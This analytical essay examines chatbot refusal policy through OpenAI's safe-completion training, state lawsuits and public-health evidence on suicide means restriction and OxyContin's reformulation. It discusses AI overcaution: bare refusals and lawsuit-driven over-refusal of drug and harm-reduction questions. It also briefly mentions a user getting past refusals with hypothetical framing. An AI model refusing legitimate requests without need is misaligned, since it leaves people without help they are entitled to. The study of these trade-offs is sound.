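OpenAI changed how it trains refusals in August 2025. Until then, its models had learned to answer or refuse requests based largely on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks. The older model o3 fully answered the one that sounded like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded suspicious. Nelson's hypothetical questions exploited a similar weakness.

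Safe completion, the new method, judges the answer. During training, the model writes a response and receives two scores between 0 and 1. The safety score *s* is 1 if the response follows OpenAI's content policy and falls towards 0 for more serious violations. The helpfulness score *h* is high if the response does what the user asked, or if it explains a refusal and offers a good alternative. The model's reward is the product of the two:

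*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose somebody asks a question that the model can't safely answer in full. The scores in this table are hypothetical.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General information and a safer alternative | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

A model trained this way learns to give the third response. Bare refusals receive almost as little reward as dangerous answers, so training favors responses that offer something useful and safe. If the user plainly states an intention to do harm, OpenAI's policy still calls for a refusal, even when the information is general.

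Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. They compared GPT-5, which had the new training, with o3, and compared two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. An automated grader judged GPT-5's answers safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. People then rated answers to 2,000 requests about illegal behaviour without knowing which model had written each answer.

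| Comparison | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Small model with refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Small model with safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The small models are better evidence than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, because GPT-5 was also newer and more capable. They show a large gain in helpfulness and little change in safety. Part of the gain that the automated grader found comes from its scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and any safety advice a higher one. The human ratings don't have that problem, but the raters weren't the people who had asked the questions, so nobody knows whether the askers found the answers useful or what they did next.

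The published results cover illegal behaviour, erotic content, hate and private data, but not self-harm, so they can't show whether the method would have helped Adam Raine. If the policy behind the safety score treats all practical advice on drug use as a violation, a careful harm-reduction answer gets no reward, even if it would prevent overdoses. Developers can use safe completions to train models to give safer-use information, but they still have to decide whether to allow it.

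Later research has mostly tried to improve refusals. *PsychoSafe* (2026) built 8,019 examples of refusals based on psychological practice, with empathy and referral to outside help. Prompts based on the same approach raised the quality of refusals by 28.1 percent over a generic prompt, on the researchers' own criteria. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests are refused. Better refusals suit self-harm well but do less for someone with a factual question about a drug, who would still get no answer.

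### Lawsuits and the incentive to refuse

On 14 October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, coached people to harm themselves and helped them plan violence. Florida had sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report from the newsletter Platformer.

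OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. It also asked for industry-wide rules. Such rules would clearly serve OpenAI's interests, but they would also serve states that want to protect teenagers, because a rule for ChatGPT alone could lead some teenagers to switch to a product with weaker safeguards.

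Such suits give developers a strong reason to make their products safer, and settlements can be very large. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that Meta had just agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. But the suits put more pressure on developers to avoid harmful answers than harmful refusals. If a chatbot gives fatal advice, the conversation is evidence, whereas if it refuses and the person dies after following a forum's advice, the family may never learn of the refusal and would have trouble blaming the developer for it. A company that wants to avoid lawsuits may therefore refuse too many drug questions, even if more people get hurt as a result.

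### What people do after a refusal

Researchers appear not to have tracked what people do after a chatbot refuses a question about drugs or self-harm. Kireyev likewise could not follow users who left a conversation after other refusals. According to *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, an April 2026 review of AI in addiction care, no known study had evaluated language models as dedicated harm-reduction tools. Nelson's return to ChatGPT is a single case of what someone did after a refusal, and it became public because he died.

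Many people probably keep looking when a chatbot refuses their drug questions. Rhana Hashemi, a Stanford researcher who works on drug education, argues that when institutions offer no credible information, young people still search for it, but without an adult they trust. Wang and colleagues point out that stigma and the fear of prosecution keep people who use drugs away from ordinary services. Official websites can't respond to an individual's situation, and forums rely on volunteers who may be asleep when someone urgently needs an answer. Still, an experienced forum member may recognise an emergency that a flattering chatbot would miss.

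For suicide, the alternatives are more dangerous, because some forums encourage it and an altered open-weight model may answer anything. This is a reason for a chatbot to keep talking with a person after declining to discuss methods, but not to provide the methods, since the developer would then be causing the harm it hoped to prevent.

The best argument against answering drug questions is that a friendly, knowledgeable reply can make drug use seem normal. Whether that outweighs the benefit depends on how good the advice is. Suppose 100 people will take a drug whatever the chatbot does, and its advice halves their risk of serious harm. The chatbot would have to lead another 100 people to take the drug, with the same advice, for total harm to return to its old level. If the advice reduced the risk by only a tenth, about 11 new users would be enough. The models in HRIPBench often got numbers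 wrong, so a developer should not assume that its chatbot's advice would halve the risk.

A harm-reduction service could learn more by offering clients two versions of a chatbot. Both would respond to emergencies in the same way. For other questions, one would refer people to staff, and the other would also give information that the service had checked. After three months, researchers could compare overdoses, drug use, contact with staff and the other sources people had consulted. Such a trial would be ethical only with adults who already use drugs, so it couldn't measure the effect on curious teenagers. Until someone measures that effect, the case for giving safer-use information is much stronger for adults than for minors.

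## Restricting access to means of suicide

Researchers know little about where people go after a chatbot turns them away, but much more about means restriction, a form of suicide prevention that makes a method harder to reach or less lethal. In the best-studied cases, restricting one method probably shifted some deaths to others, but usually fewer than it prevented. These findings count against the common objection that anyone who wants to die will find another way.

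A simple measure of this is the offset, the rise in deaths by other methods divided by the fall in deaths by the restricted one. If a restricted method causes 100 fewer deaths and other methods cause 20 more, the offset is 20 percent. If all the additional deaths are of people who switched, the offset equals the substitution share multiplied by the relative harm. An offset of 20 percent could therefore mean that a fifth of people switched to an equally lethal method or that two fifths switched to a method half as lethal, and death statistics alone can't distinguish between the two.

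### Household gas in Britain

In the 1950s the gas piped into British homes was poisonous, and it accounted for about half of all suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers gradually removed the poison over the next two decades, and people could still cook and heat their homes with gas. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that annual suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they kept rising in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40 percent of the deaths in 1963 and almost none in 1975. These figures imply that annual gas suicides fell by about 2,270 while annual suicides by other methods rose by only about 250, offsetting 11 percent of the fall in gas deaths.

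The result looks less impressive over a longer period. Lester, in *Controlling Crime Facilitators*, cites the same two researchers' counts for 1958 and 1977. Gas deaths fell from 2,637 to 8, while deaths by other methods rose from 2,661 to 3,936, offsetting 48 percent of the fall. But more than half of that rise had happened by 1963, when annual deaths by other methods were up by about 770 and annual gas deaths were down by only about 350. Switching can therefore explain less than half of the early rise. Something else was also increasing suicides, so 48 percent is probably too high an estimate of switching.

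The 11 percent figure could also be too low. If suicides by other methods would have fallen after 1963 for unrelated reasons, switching could have hidden that fall. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, considered whether better psychiatric services or voluntary agencies could explain the drop in suicides, and doubted it. Better care should have reduced suicides by every method, but those not involving gas had generally increased, while gas suicides had fallen in every age group and both sexes, in step with the amount of poison in the gas.

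The economy doesn't explain the drop either, because unemployment was rising at the time. In *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, Kreitman and Platt found that suicides by other methods rose and fell closely with unemployment between 1955 and 1980 (a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match). Some of the increase in other methods may therefore have come from unemployment rather than from people switching from gas. The correlation is weaker evidence than 0.88 suggests, because any two figures that rise over the same decades will correlate, and it was lower, at 0.70, for 1964 to 1974.

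Total suicides did not clearly fall in Scotland or the Netherlands when the gas there became safe. In *Crime as Opportunity* (1989), Clarke and Mayhew argued that suicide was already increasing in both places and that this hid the benefit. Lester's later analyses found signs of people switching to other methods in the Netherlands but none in Scotland. But Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* that the rate of suicide by other methods rose to 1.57 times its earlier level in Scotland, compared with 1.28 times in England and Wales. Such before-and-after ratios can't separate switching from an existing upward trend.

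*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), an overview of 20 earlier reviews, summarises Lim and colleagues' results for gas in 13 countries. Gas suicides fell in all 13, but suicides by other methods rose in eight, fell in two and did not change in three. Restricting gas saved many lives in England and Wales, but this does not prove that people never switch to another method.

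### Army guns in Switzerland

Later studies measured switching more carefully, by comparing deaths after a restriction with a forecast based on the earlier trend. One of the best studies examined the Swiss army, whose part-time soldiers keep their guns at home between training courses. From March 2003 to February 2004, a reform cut the army from about 400,000 soldiers to 200,000, mainly by discharging men at 33 instead of 43. It also became harder and more expensive for soldiers to buy their guns when they left.

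*Change in Suicide Rates in Switzerland Before and After Firearm Restriction* (Reisch et al., 2013) compared suicides among men aged 18 to 43 in the five years after the reform with the number forecast. Each year there were 2.64 fewer gun suicides per 100,000 men than expected and 0.48 more suicides by other methods. In total, there were about 30 fewer suicides a year, and the effect did not fade during the study. Suicide rates did not change significantly among women of the same age or men aged 44 to 53, whom the reform hardly affected. This makes a nationwide cause, such as better mental health care, less likely.

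The study's best-known figure is that other methods replaced 22 percent of the gun suicides. This figure is the rise in suicides by other methods, 0.48, divided by the net fall of 2.16. Dividing the same rise by the fall in gun suicides gives the offset, which is 18 percent. Both figures are very uncertain, because the plausible range for the change in other methods runs from a fall of 0.27 to a rise of 1.22. The offset could therefore be zero or as high as 46 percent, which would still mean that other methods replaced less than half of the prevented gun deaths.

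The evidence on guns is weaker elsewhere. Lester compared American states, regions and other countries and often found that places with more guns had more gun suicides but fewer by other methods, which suggests that people switch methods. Steeg and colleagues report that newer reviews suggest gun restrictions may reduce suicide, but the effects are small and the studies have serious weaknesses.

### Pesticides in Sri Lanka

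In Sri Lanka, one restriction worked and another may have backfired. Pesticide poisoning is a common method of suicide in farming areas, where many families keep pesticides at home. Between 2008 and 2011, the government phased out three of the most toxic products.

*Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) reports that pesticide suicides then halved, from 8.5 per 100,000 people in 2011 to 4.2 in 2015. Suicides by other methods rose from 9.9 to 10.1, offsetting only 5 percent of the fall. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, a study of police and hospital records over a longer period, also found limited switching. It attributes large falls in suicide among young men and older women partly to pesticide bans, but rates remained high among young women, so restricting a method may not be enough for every group.

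Hospital records help explain why so few deaths shifted to other methods. Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues (2024), in *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka*, followed 79,780 patients at ten hospitals between 2002 and 2019. Many people still poisoned themselves after the first bans, but pesticides accounted for a smaller share of poisonings, and the proportion of pesticide patients who died fell by two thirds.

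From 2015 Sri Lanka also banned four much less toxic pesticides, for reasons unrelated to poisoning. These bans did not reduce the share of poisonings that involved pesticides, and the death rate among pesticide patients nearly doubled relative to the earlier trend, probably because people used more toxic products that were still on sale. Without statistical adjustments, the rise was smaller, at roughly 40 percent, and several hospitals had stopped enrolling patients by then. The death rate also stayed well below its level before the first bans. Still, this is a fairly clear example of a restriction that may have made things worse by removing a less dangerous option and leaving a more dangerous one.

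### Smaller packs of painkillers in Britain

In September 1998 the British government limited how many painkillers shops could sell in one pack. *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2013) estimates that paracetamol poisoning deaths in England and Wales were 43 percent lower over the next 11 years than the earlier trend predicted, or 765 fewer in total. Residual use remained high, as hospitals did not see fewer overdoses, but the overdoses were smaller and much less deadly. Hawton and colleagues explain that many people take what they already have at home, especially when they act on impulse.

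They could not estimate how many people had switched to other methods. An earlier study, *UK legislation on analgesic packs*, found that overdoses of another common painkiller rose after the change, with little or no effect on deaths.

Researchers disagree about whether the smaller packs caused the fall in deaths. *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* (Morgan and colleagues, 2007) found that deaths fell from an average of 212 a year in the six years before the change to 154 in the six years after. But deaths from other drugs were also declining, and the study found little evidence that the rule was responsible, as Buckley and Gunnell (2007) point out in a commentary, *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* Hawton and colleagues used a longer series, in which deaths from other drugs fell by 25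 percent but did not drop suddenly in 1998, as paracetamol deaths did. However, the sudden drop in paracetamol deaths disappeared when they moved the starting date back nine months, to when manufacturers had begun changing the packs. The rule probably saved lives, though perhaps fewer than 765.

Australia introduced similar limits in February 2025. It is too early to evaluate them fully, according to a May 2026 study, *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*.

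### Two follow-ups of a bridge barrier in Toronto

A barrier at one bridge should be especially easy to get around, because every other bridge stays open. Toronto finished one at the Bloor Street Viaduct in 2003. The first follow-up, summarised by the University of Bristol, covered the four years after the barrier and suggested that deaths had moved elsewhere. *Did the suicide barrier work after all?* (Sinyor, Schaffer and colleagues, 2017) extended the follow-up to 11 years and reached the opposite conclusion. The table shows average deaths a year.

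| Place or type of death | First follow-up, before and after | Later follow-up, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The viaduct | 9.3 → 0 | 9.0 → 0.1 |
| Other bridges | 8.7 → 14.2 | 9.6 → 10.0 |
| All jumping deaths in Toronto | 56.4 → 56.6 | 57.0 → 51.3 |

Sinyor and colleagues think newspaper coverage contributed to the early rise in suicides at other bridges. Major publications ran 207 articles about suicide at the viaduct between 1998 and 2003, and years with more of these articles preceded years with more deaths at bridges but fewer at buildings. The coverage may therefore have influenced where people died more than how many people died.

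The later follow-up is good evidence that the early rise at other bridges was temporary, but weaker evidence that the barrier reduced suicide in the city as a whole. The fall in all jumping deaths was not statistically significant, and over the same years Toronto's suicides by other means fell by 16 percent. If jumping deaths away from the viaduct had fallen by the same percentage, there would have been about 40 a year instead of 51. That difference of about 11 is larger than the nine deaths a year that the barrier prevented at the viaduct. Jumping deaths and other suicides may have followed different trends, but Toronto's figures don't rule out complete displacement.

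Results from several cities are more reassuring. Steeg and colleagues cite an analysis by Pirkis and colleagues in which deaths fell by 86 percent at sites with new barriers and rose by 44 percent at sites nearby. According to Sinyor and colleagues, jumping deaths in those cities fell by a net 28 percent. *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* also reports a lower rate across the Australian state of Victoria after a barrier went up at one bridge.

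Another analysis in the overview, based on seven studies, estimated that suicides at other sites rose by 46 percent, with a plausible range from a fall of 16 percent to a rise of 154 percent. It reported this as "no significant increase", but the studies were too small to rule out considerable displacement.

The research as a whole has similar limits. Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality, often because the reviewers had not registered a plan in advance or listed the studies they excluded. Both practices were less common when some of the reviews were written. The reviews of barriers also relied on the same few sites. Apart from pesticide bans, nearly all the evidence comes from rich countries.

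### Why most of the deaths did not move

Researchers usually give three reasons why deaths don't simply move to another method. Suicidal crises are often short, so a delay can outlast the worst of them. Many people also have a particular method in mind and don't see other methods as equivalent. Finally, governments tend to restrict the most lethal methods, so people who do switch are more likely to survive. Sri Lanka's first bans and the British painkiller rule support the third reason particularly well, because many people still harmed themselves but fewer died.

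The first explanation also depends on what happens to people after a crisis. In 1978 the psychologist Richard Seiden published a follow-up of 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco between 1937 and 1971. About 94 percent were still alive or had died of natural causes, which contradicts the belief that stopping a suicide only postpones it.

However, Seiden's study can't show how well a barrier works. People whom a passer-by or police officer stopped may have been less determined than others. Someone had also intervened and perhaps found them treatment, whereas a person who turns back at a barrier may get no help. The study also had no similar group of people whom nobody had stopped. The danger can also last much longer than one crisis. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt*, a 37-year follow-up of people who had survived self-poisoning,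 found that suicides were still occurring decades after the attempt, though researchers often estimate that 85 to 90 percent of people who survive an attempt never die by suicide.

Both results are reasons to offer help as well as restrict a method. Anyone having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988 in the United States, call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland, or contact a local crisis line or emergency services elsewhere.

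The spread of new suicide methods is also evidence that people don't treat methods as interchangeable. If people only switched methods, the total number of suicides would stay the same. *Suicide epidemics* examined three periods in England and Wales and Taiwan when a new method spread, separately for men and women, and found that the total rose in five of the six series. In one of them, the new method added 7.4 deaths per 100,000 men while deaths by all other methods fell by only 0.9.

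### Friction as an AI safeguard

Few AI safeguards remove a danger as completely as the change of gas did. Many only make something slower or more awkward to do, through a delay before an answer, a warning, an age check, or a refusal to give details. The closest public-health measures suggest that such friction can help but usually does less than removing the danger. Most of the results in the table come from Steeg and colleagues' overview, but the result for cameras comes from Shin, Pirkis and colleagues (2024), *Change in incidents of suicidal acts after intervention on a bridge*.

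| AI safeguard | Similar public-health measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before access | Background checks or waiting periods for handguns in American states | Lower gun suicide rates, but very low certainty |
| Vetting of users | Licences for hazardous pesticides | Less effective than bans |
| Monitoring | Cameras on a South Korean bridge | 2.4 times as many rescues, no clear change in deaths |
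| Answering without dangerous details | Smaller packs of painkillers | Fewer hospital admissions, mixed results for deaths |

With the cameras, rescuers reached many more people, but the study could not show that fewer died, perhaps because it included only 35 deaths. Similarly, developers can count how often a chatbot refers people to a crisis line, but that count does not show whether fewer people die.

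Friction changes what people do online. Refusals ended some of the chatbot conversations that Kireyev studied, and age checks reduced total searches for the two largest pornography sites. Neither result measures how much harm the friction prevented.

The precedent fits AI best in suicide prevention, since a person in a crisis may act on impulse. The evidence on new methods gives developers another reason to withhold details, because a chatbot could introduce someone to a method they had never considered. A refusal can prevent that even if the information is on the web, as long as the person doesn't look for it there.

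But a chatbot's refusal is a much weaker barrier than Britain's switch to safe gas, because nobody in Britain could get the old gas from another company. One chatbot's refusal is more like a barrier at one bridge. A person can still use search engines, forums and other chatbots, and reaching them takes seconds instead of a journey across the city. A rule covering every major chatbot would be closer to the British case, though it still wouldn't reach private copies of open-weight models. A person also needs to find information only once, unlike a physical object.

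Sri Lanka's second round of bans suggests that developers should consider what will remain available before they restrict a capability. A chatbot that refused to talk about suicide at all could leave some people with only forums that encourage it, much as the bans on milder pesticides left the more toxic ones on sale.

The precedent applies poorly when a person has time, a lasting motive and an equally good substitute. A criminal group that plans to break into a company over several weeks won't abandon the plan because of a one-day delay in getting a chatbot's help, and it can download an open-weight model in the meantime. A lasting need can also lead people to switch to a substitute, as when people dependent on opioids moved to heroin after the painkiller OxyContin became harder to misuse.

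Even for computer attacks, friction may stop some curious or impulsive people, but those people may not do most of the damage. In a hypothetical case, a developer makes new customers wait a day before they can use its model's hacking functions. Of 1,000 people who want to misuse them, 700 are acting on a whim and 300 have a plan. The wait deters 60 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second, so 435 people give up. But if the 300 planners would have caused 90 percent of the damage, the total falls by only about 10 percent, and by less if some of the 435 switch to another model.

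A developer could estimate such figures for its own service by imposing a delay on some randomly chosen new customers. If most of them came back the next day with the same request, the delay would have deterred few people. This experiment would suit requests about computer security but not requests for suicide methods, because no comparison group should receive those details. For people in crisis, researchers could compare different supportive replies that all leave out the details, and ask those who agree to a follow-up whether they got help and how they were a week later.

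## The reformulation of OxyContin and the move to heroin

Most of the restrictions on means of suicide seem to have prevented more deaths than they shifted to other methods. The results were much less encouraging when the maker of the painkiller OxyContin made it harder to misuse in the United States in 2010. Fewer people misused it, but heroin deaths rose sharply and total overdose deaths did not fall.

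OxyContin is Purdue Pharma's brand of oxycodone, an opioid like morphine and heroin. The original pill, on sale from 1996, released a large dose slowly over 12 hours. People who tampered with it could get the whole dose at once, which made addiction and overdose more likely. In August 2010 Purdue replaced it with a version that was much harder to tamper with. Patients who took it as prescribed got the same pain relief at the same price.

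People could still misuse the new pill by swallowing too many. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*, a study of a Canadian dispute over whether to require tamper-resistant pills, notes that tampering played no part in most opioid deaths in Canada.

### Comparing states with more and less misuse

American heroin deaths more than tripled between 2010 and 2014, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. The timing alone doesn't show that reformulated OxyContin was responsible, because governments were also tightening other rules on painkillers. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) therefore compares states. The reformulation should have had a larger effect in states where more people had misused the original pill. The share of people who had misused it ranged from 0.26 percent in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island.

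Before 2010, states with high and low OxyContin misuse had nearly the same heroin death rates and trends. From 2011, heroin deaths rose faster in the high-misuse states. Between 2010 and 2014, OxyContin misuse fell by about 40 percent nationally, and by nearly half in the quarter of states where it had been most common. Each percentage point by which misuse fell because of the new pill led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013. Since one percentage point is 1,000 people per 100,000, this is about three more heroin deaths a year for every 1,000 fewer people misusing OxyContin.

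Alpert and colleagues estimate that without the reformulation, heroin deaths would have risen by 21 percent between 2010 and 2013, instead of the actual 101 percent. On that basis, the reformulation caused up to 80 percent of the rise. The figure is uncertain because it depends on predicting heroin deaths in a state with no OxyContin misuse, and every state had some. They found no clear change in total overdose deaths, though their data were too noisy to rule out a modest rise or fall.

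In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) date the change to the third quarter of 2010, when oxycodone shipments stopped rising. Heroin deaths began to climb that September, a month after the reformulation. None of seven other opioids showed a similar downturn. Evans and colleagues conclude that a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented, but their evidence doesn't support so exact a claim. They found no significant change in the trend of heroin and opioid deaths combined, which is also compatible with a small net benefit.

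Among states with high oxycodone use, the growth in combined deaths slowed where heroin had been scarce but not where it had been plentiful. The new pill may therefore have saved lives where heroin was hard to find.

Heroin deaths could rise this much even if most users didn't switch. Alpert and colleagues cite a small survey of OxyContin users in which a third had replaced it with other drugs, and 70 percent of those had chosen heroin. About 23 percent of all the users had therefore switched to heroin, while only 3 percent had stopped taking drugs. Evans and colleagues estimate that 0.5 percent of heroin users die of an overdose each year, compared with 0.15 percent of people who misuse painkillers. The relative harm is about 3.3, so if 30 of every 100 people who gave up painkillers moved to heroin, the added deaths among them would cancel out the deaths avoided among the other 70. OxyContin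 misusers were probably in more danger than the average painkiller misuser, so the true ratio may be lower.

### The growth of the illegal market

Two of the same researchers, Powell and Pacula (2020), extended the comparison of states to 2017 in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*. They estimate that the new pill added 1.7 overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2013, an increase of 14 percent, and 11.6 per 100,000 in 2017, which more than doubled the rate.

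They think the new heroin users enlarged the illegal market and that suppliers looked for cheaper ways to serve it. From about 2013, dealers increasingly mixed heroin with fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 50 times as strong. Deaths from synthetic opioids rose most in the states where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Cocaine deaths also rose more in these states, but nearly all of the additional deaths also involved a synthetic opioid. Some users may have combined the drugs on purpose, but dealers were probably also mixing fentanyl into cocaine. If so, some of the harm reached people who had never misused OxyContin, and the risk offset had partly become a risk transfer.

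The 2017 estimate is less certain than the 2013 estimate. It also relies on a hypothetical state without OxyContin misuse, and it implies that overdose deaths would otherwise have gradually fallen after 2010. Powell and Pacula acknowledge that this fall may only be a result of extrapolating too far. Fentanyl may also have reached some states earlier for reasons unrelated to OxyContin.

### Other explanations for the heroin deaths

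Heroin was becoming easier to get regardless of the reformulation. Its price, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than $3,000 per pure gram in 1981 to less than $500 in 2012, and Mexican networks had begun delivering it to suburban and rural customers who ordered by phone. *The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle* treats the restrictions on painkillers as probably only one cause of the heroin deaths. *Vital Signs*, a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, cites an analysis of 28 states that found no association between falls in painkiller deaths and rises in heroin deaths.

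But a growing national supply doesn't explain why heroin deaths turned upwards so suddenly, or why they rose most in states where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Alpert and colleagues also found that heroin prices had not fallen more in those states. The 28-state analysis is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who left OxyContin for another painkiller could still die of a painkiller overdose. The new pill probably had a much larger effect because users could switch to cheap heroin.

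A crackdown on Florida clinics that sold painkillers freely may also have contributed to the rise in heroin deaths. Evans and colleagues calculate that it explains at most a quarter of the rise in the states whose residents had used these clinics.

Whether users went straight from OxyContin to heroin is less clear. In *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, Zhang and Guth (2021) used sales records that earlier researchers didn't have. OxyContin made up only 3 percent of the oxycodone pills sold from 2006 to 2012, or about 20 percent when pills are weighted by strength. In metropolitan areas with high OxyContin misuse, unbranded oxycodone replaced about 68 percent of the lost OxyContin sales. Heroin deaths later rose where unbranded oxycodone had been common. Zhang and Guth found that the reformulation had no overall effect on heroin or opioid deaths. When they left out unbranded pills, they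 got the same result as the earlier studies.

*Revisiting the OxyContin reformulation* suggests that some users moved first to Opana ER, another high-dose painkiller, and then to heroin when the maker of Opana ER reformulated it too in February 2012. This would help explain why Zhang and Guth saw no significant rise in heroin deaths until 2012. If users had been unable to switch to Opana ER from 2010, heroin deaths from 2009 to 2016 might have been up to 33 percent lower and all opioid deaths up to 44 percent lower.

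These studies differ on how much of the heroin epidemic the new OxyContin caused, but none found that the reformulation reduced total deaths. Even if Zhang and Guth are right, many users moved to a similar pill that was still easy to misuse.

Survey data on individuals seem to contradict the claim that the reformulation moved people to heroin at all. *The impact of the abuse-deterrent reformulation of extended-release OxyContin* (Wolff, Dowd and colleagues, 2020) studied 81,400 adults who had misused painkillers before the reformulation. About 17,000 had misused OxyContin, and the others served as a comparison group. Relative to that group, the OxyContin group's odds of misusing any painkiller fell by 21 percent and their odds of starting heroin fell by 58 percent. Their odds of using heroin did not change significantly.

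These results measure relative changes, however, and the groups started from very different levels. The share who had used heroin in the past year rose from 5.6 to 7.4 percent in the OxyContin group and from 0.5 to 0.7 percent in the other group. Both shares grew by a third or slightly more, so the odds ratio shows almost no difference, but the OxyContin group gained 18 heroin users per 1,000 people and the other group only two. The share who had just started using heroin stayed at 1.7 percent in the OxyContin group and rose from about 0.1 to 0.2 percent in the other group. The 58 percent therefore largely reflects an increase among people who had not misused OxyContin.

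The survey also leaves out homeless people and people in institutions, who may be among the most likely to use heroin. Wolff and colleagues provide good evidence that some people gave up painkillers, but not good evidence that few of the others turned to heroin.

### Current and future users

A restriction can harm people who already use a product while protecting those who would have started later. Current users may be dependent on the product and know where to find a substitute, while people who have never tried it have no such need and may never look for one. An average across both groups can hide the harm to one or the benefit to the other, and the balance between harm and benefit changes over time.

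In a hypothetical country, 100,000 people misuse a pill that kills 200 of them a year. Each year 10,000 people start and 10,000 stop. After a restriction, 60,000 stop and 40,000 move to a drug four times as deadly. These 40,000 gradually stop over the next ten years. Only 1,000 new people a year start, all on the deadlier drug, each using it for ten years.

| Time | Users | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
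| Before the restriction | 100,000 | 200 |
| Just after | 40,000 | 320 |
| Five years later | 25,000 | 200 |
| Ten years later | 10,000 | 80 |

Researchers who stopped counting deaths after three years would conclude that this restriction had failed. The lives it saves take ten years to offset the additional early deaths, and from then on it saves 120 lives a year. But if 5,000 people a year started on the deadlier drug instead of 1,000, deaths would reach 400 a year and stay there.

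Alpert and colleagues hoped that the new OxyContin would eventually help by deterring new misuse. Evans and colleagues found that recreational use of painkillers fell by 17 percent between 2010 and 2014, but they calculated that in the long run this might prevent only about 120 deaths a year, compared with the more than 10,000 people heroin killed in 2014.

Later evidence on future users is mixed. Powell and Pacula found that the number of people entering addiction treatment for the first time rose more in the states that the new pill affected most. This suggests that the larger illegal market was attracting new users, although some of these people may have used opioids for years before seeking treatment. *Abuse-deterrent formulations and opioid-related harms in North Carolina, 2010-2018* (DiPrete, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) found no clear long-term reduction in harm among patients prescribed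 tamper-resistant opioids.

Prescribing fewer opioids may have protected future users more than reformulating OxyContin did. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* reports that sales of prescription opioids fell by more than a third between 2011 and 2019, and that the estimated number of Americans with opioid use disorder fell from 2.1 million in 2016 to 1.6 million in 2019. It gives lower exposure to these drugs as one likely reason for the recent drop in overdose deaths. The reduction in prescribing covered many painkillers at once, whereas the reformulation changed only OxyContin.

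The distinction also matters for timing, because withdrawing a capability that people have used for years is more likely to shift risk than withholding it from the start. Purdue reformulated OxyContin after 14 years on the market, when many people already depended on it. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview before any attackers relied on it, so the decision could not push them elsewhere.

### Conditions for strong substitution

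Four conditions help explain why so much harm shifted after 2010. They hold only partly for restricted AI models.

| Condition | OxyContin | Restricted AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting demand | Many users were dependent on opioids, and few in the small survey had stopped taking drugs. | This holds for criminals who make a living from computer attacks, but not for most people after a single refusal. |
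| Ready substitute | Heroin was cheap, and other painkillers were still on sale. | This holds when an open-weight model can already do the task, but not for the newest abilities. |
| More dangerous substitute | Heroin was deadlier than the pills, and fentanyl made it deadlier still. | This usually doesn't hold for computer attacks, because the substitute is often less capable, but it may hold for someone in crisis who moves to a chatbot with no safeguards. |
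| Sellers who adapt | Dealers expanded deliveries and mixed in fentanyl. | This partly holds, because developers keep improving open-weight models and enthusiasts remove their safeguards, though often for reasons unrelated to the restriction. |

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors may resemble the OxyContin case more than Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview does. Some teenagers were already attached to their characters and could turn to other companion apps, though nobody knows how many did.

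Alpert and colleagues recommend treating addiction, which reduces demand for every substitute, and restricting the substitutes along with the original drug. For Character.AI, the first would have meant helping the teenagers who relied most on the chats before cutting off access. The second would have required rules for competing apps, which Character.AI could not impose by itself.

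## How the net effect of a restriction could be calculated

Removing the poison from household gas saved many lives in Britain, while reformulating OxyContin apparently didn't reduce overdose deaths in the United States. The same few quantities help explain both results, and a developer could use them to estimate how much harm a restriction removes.

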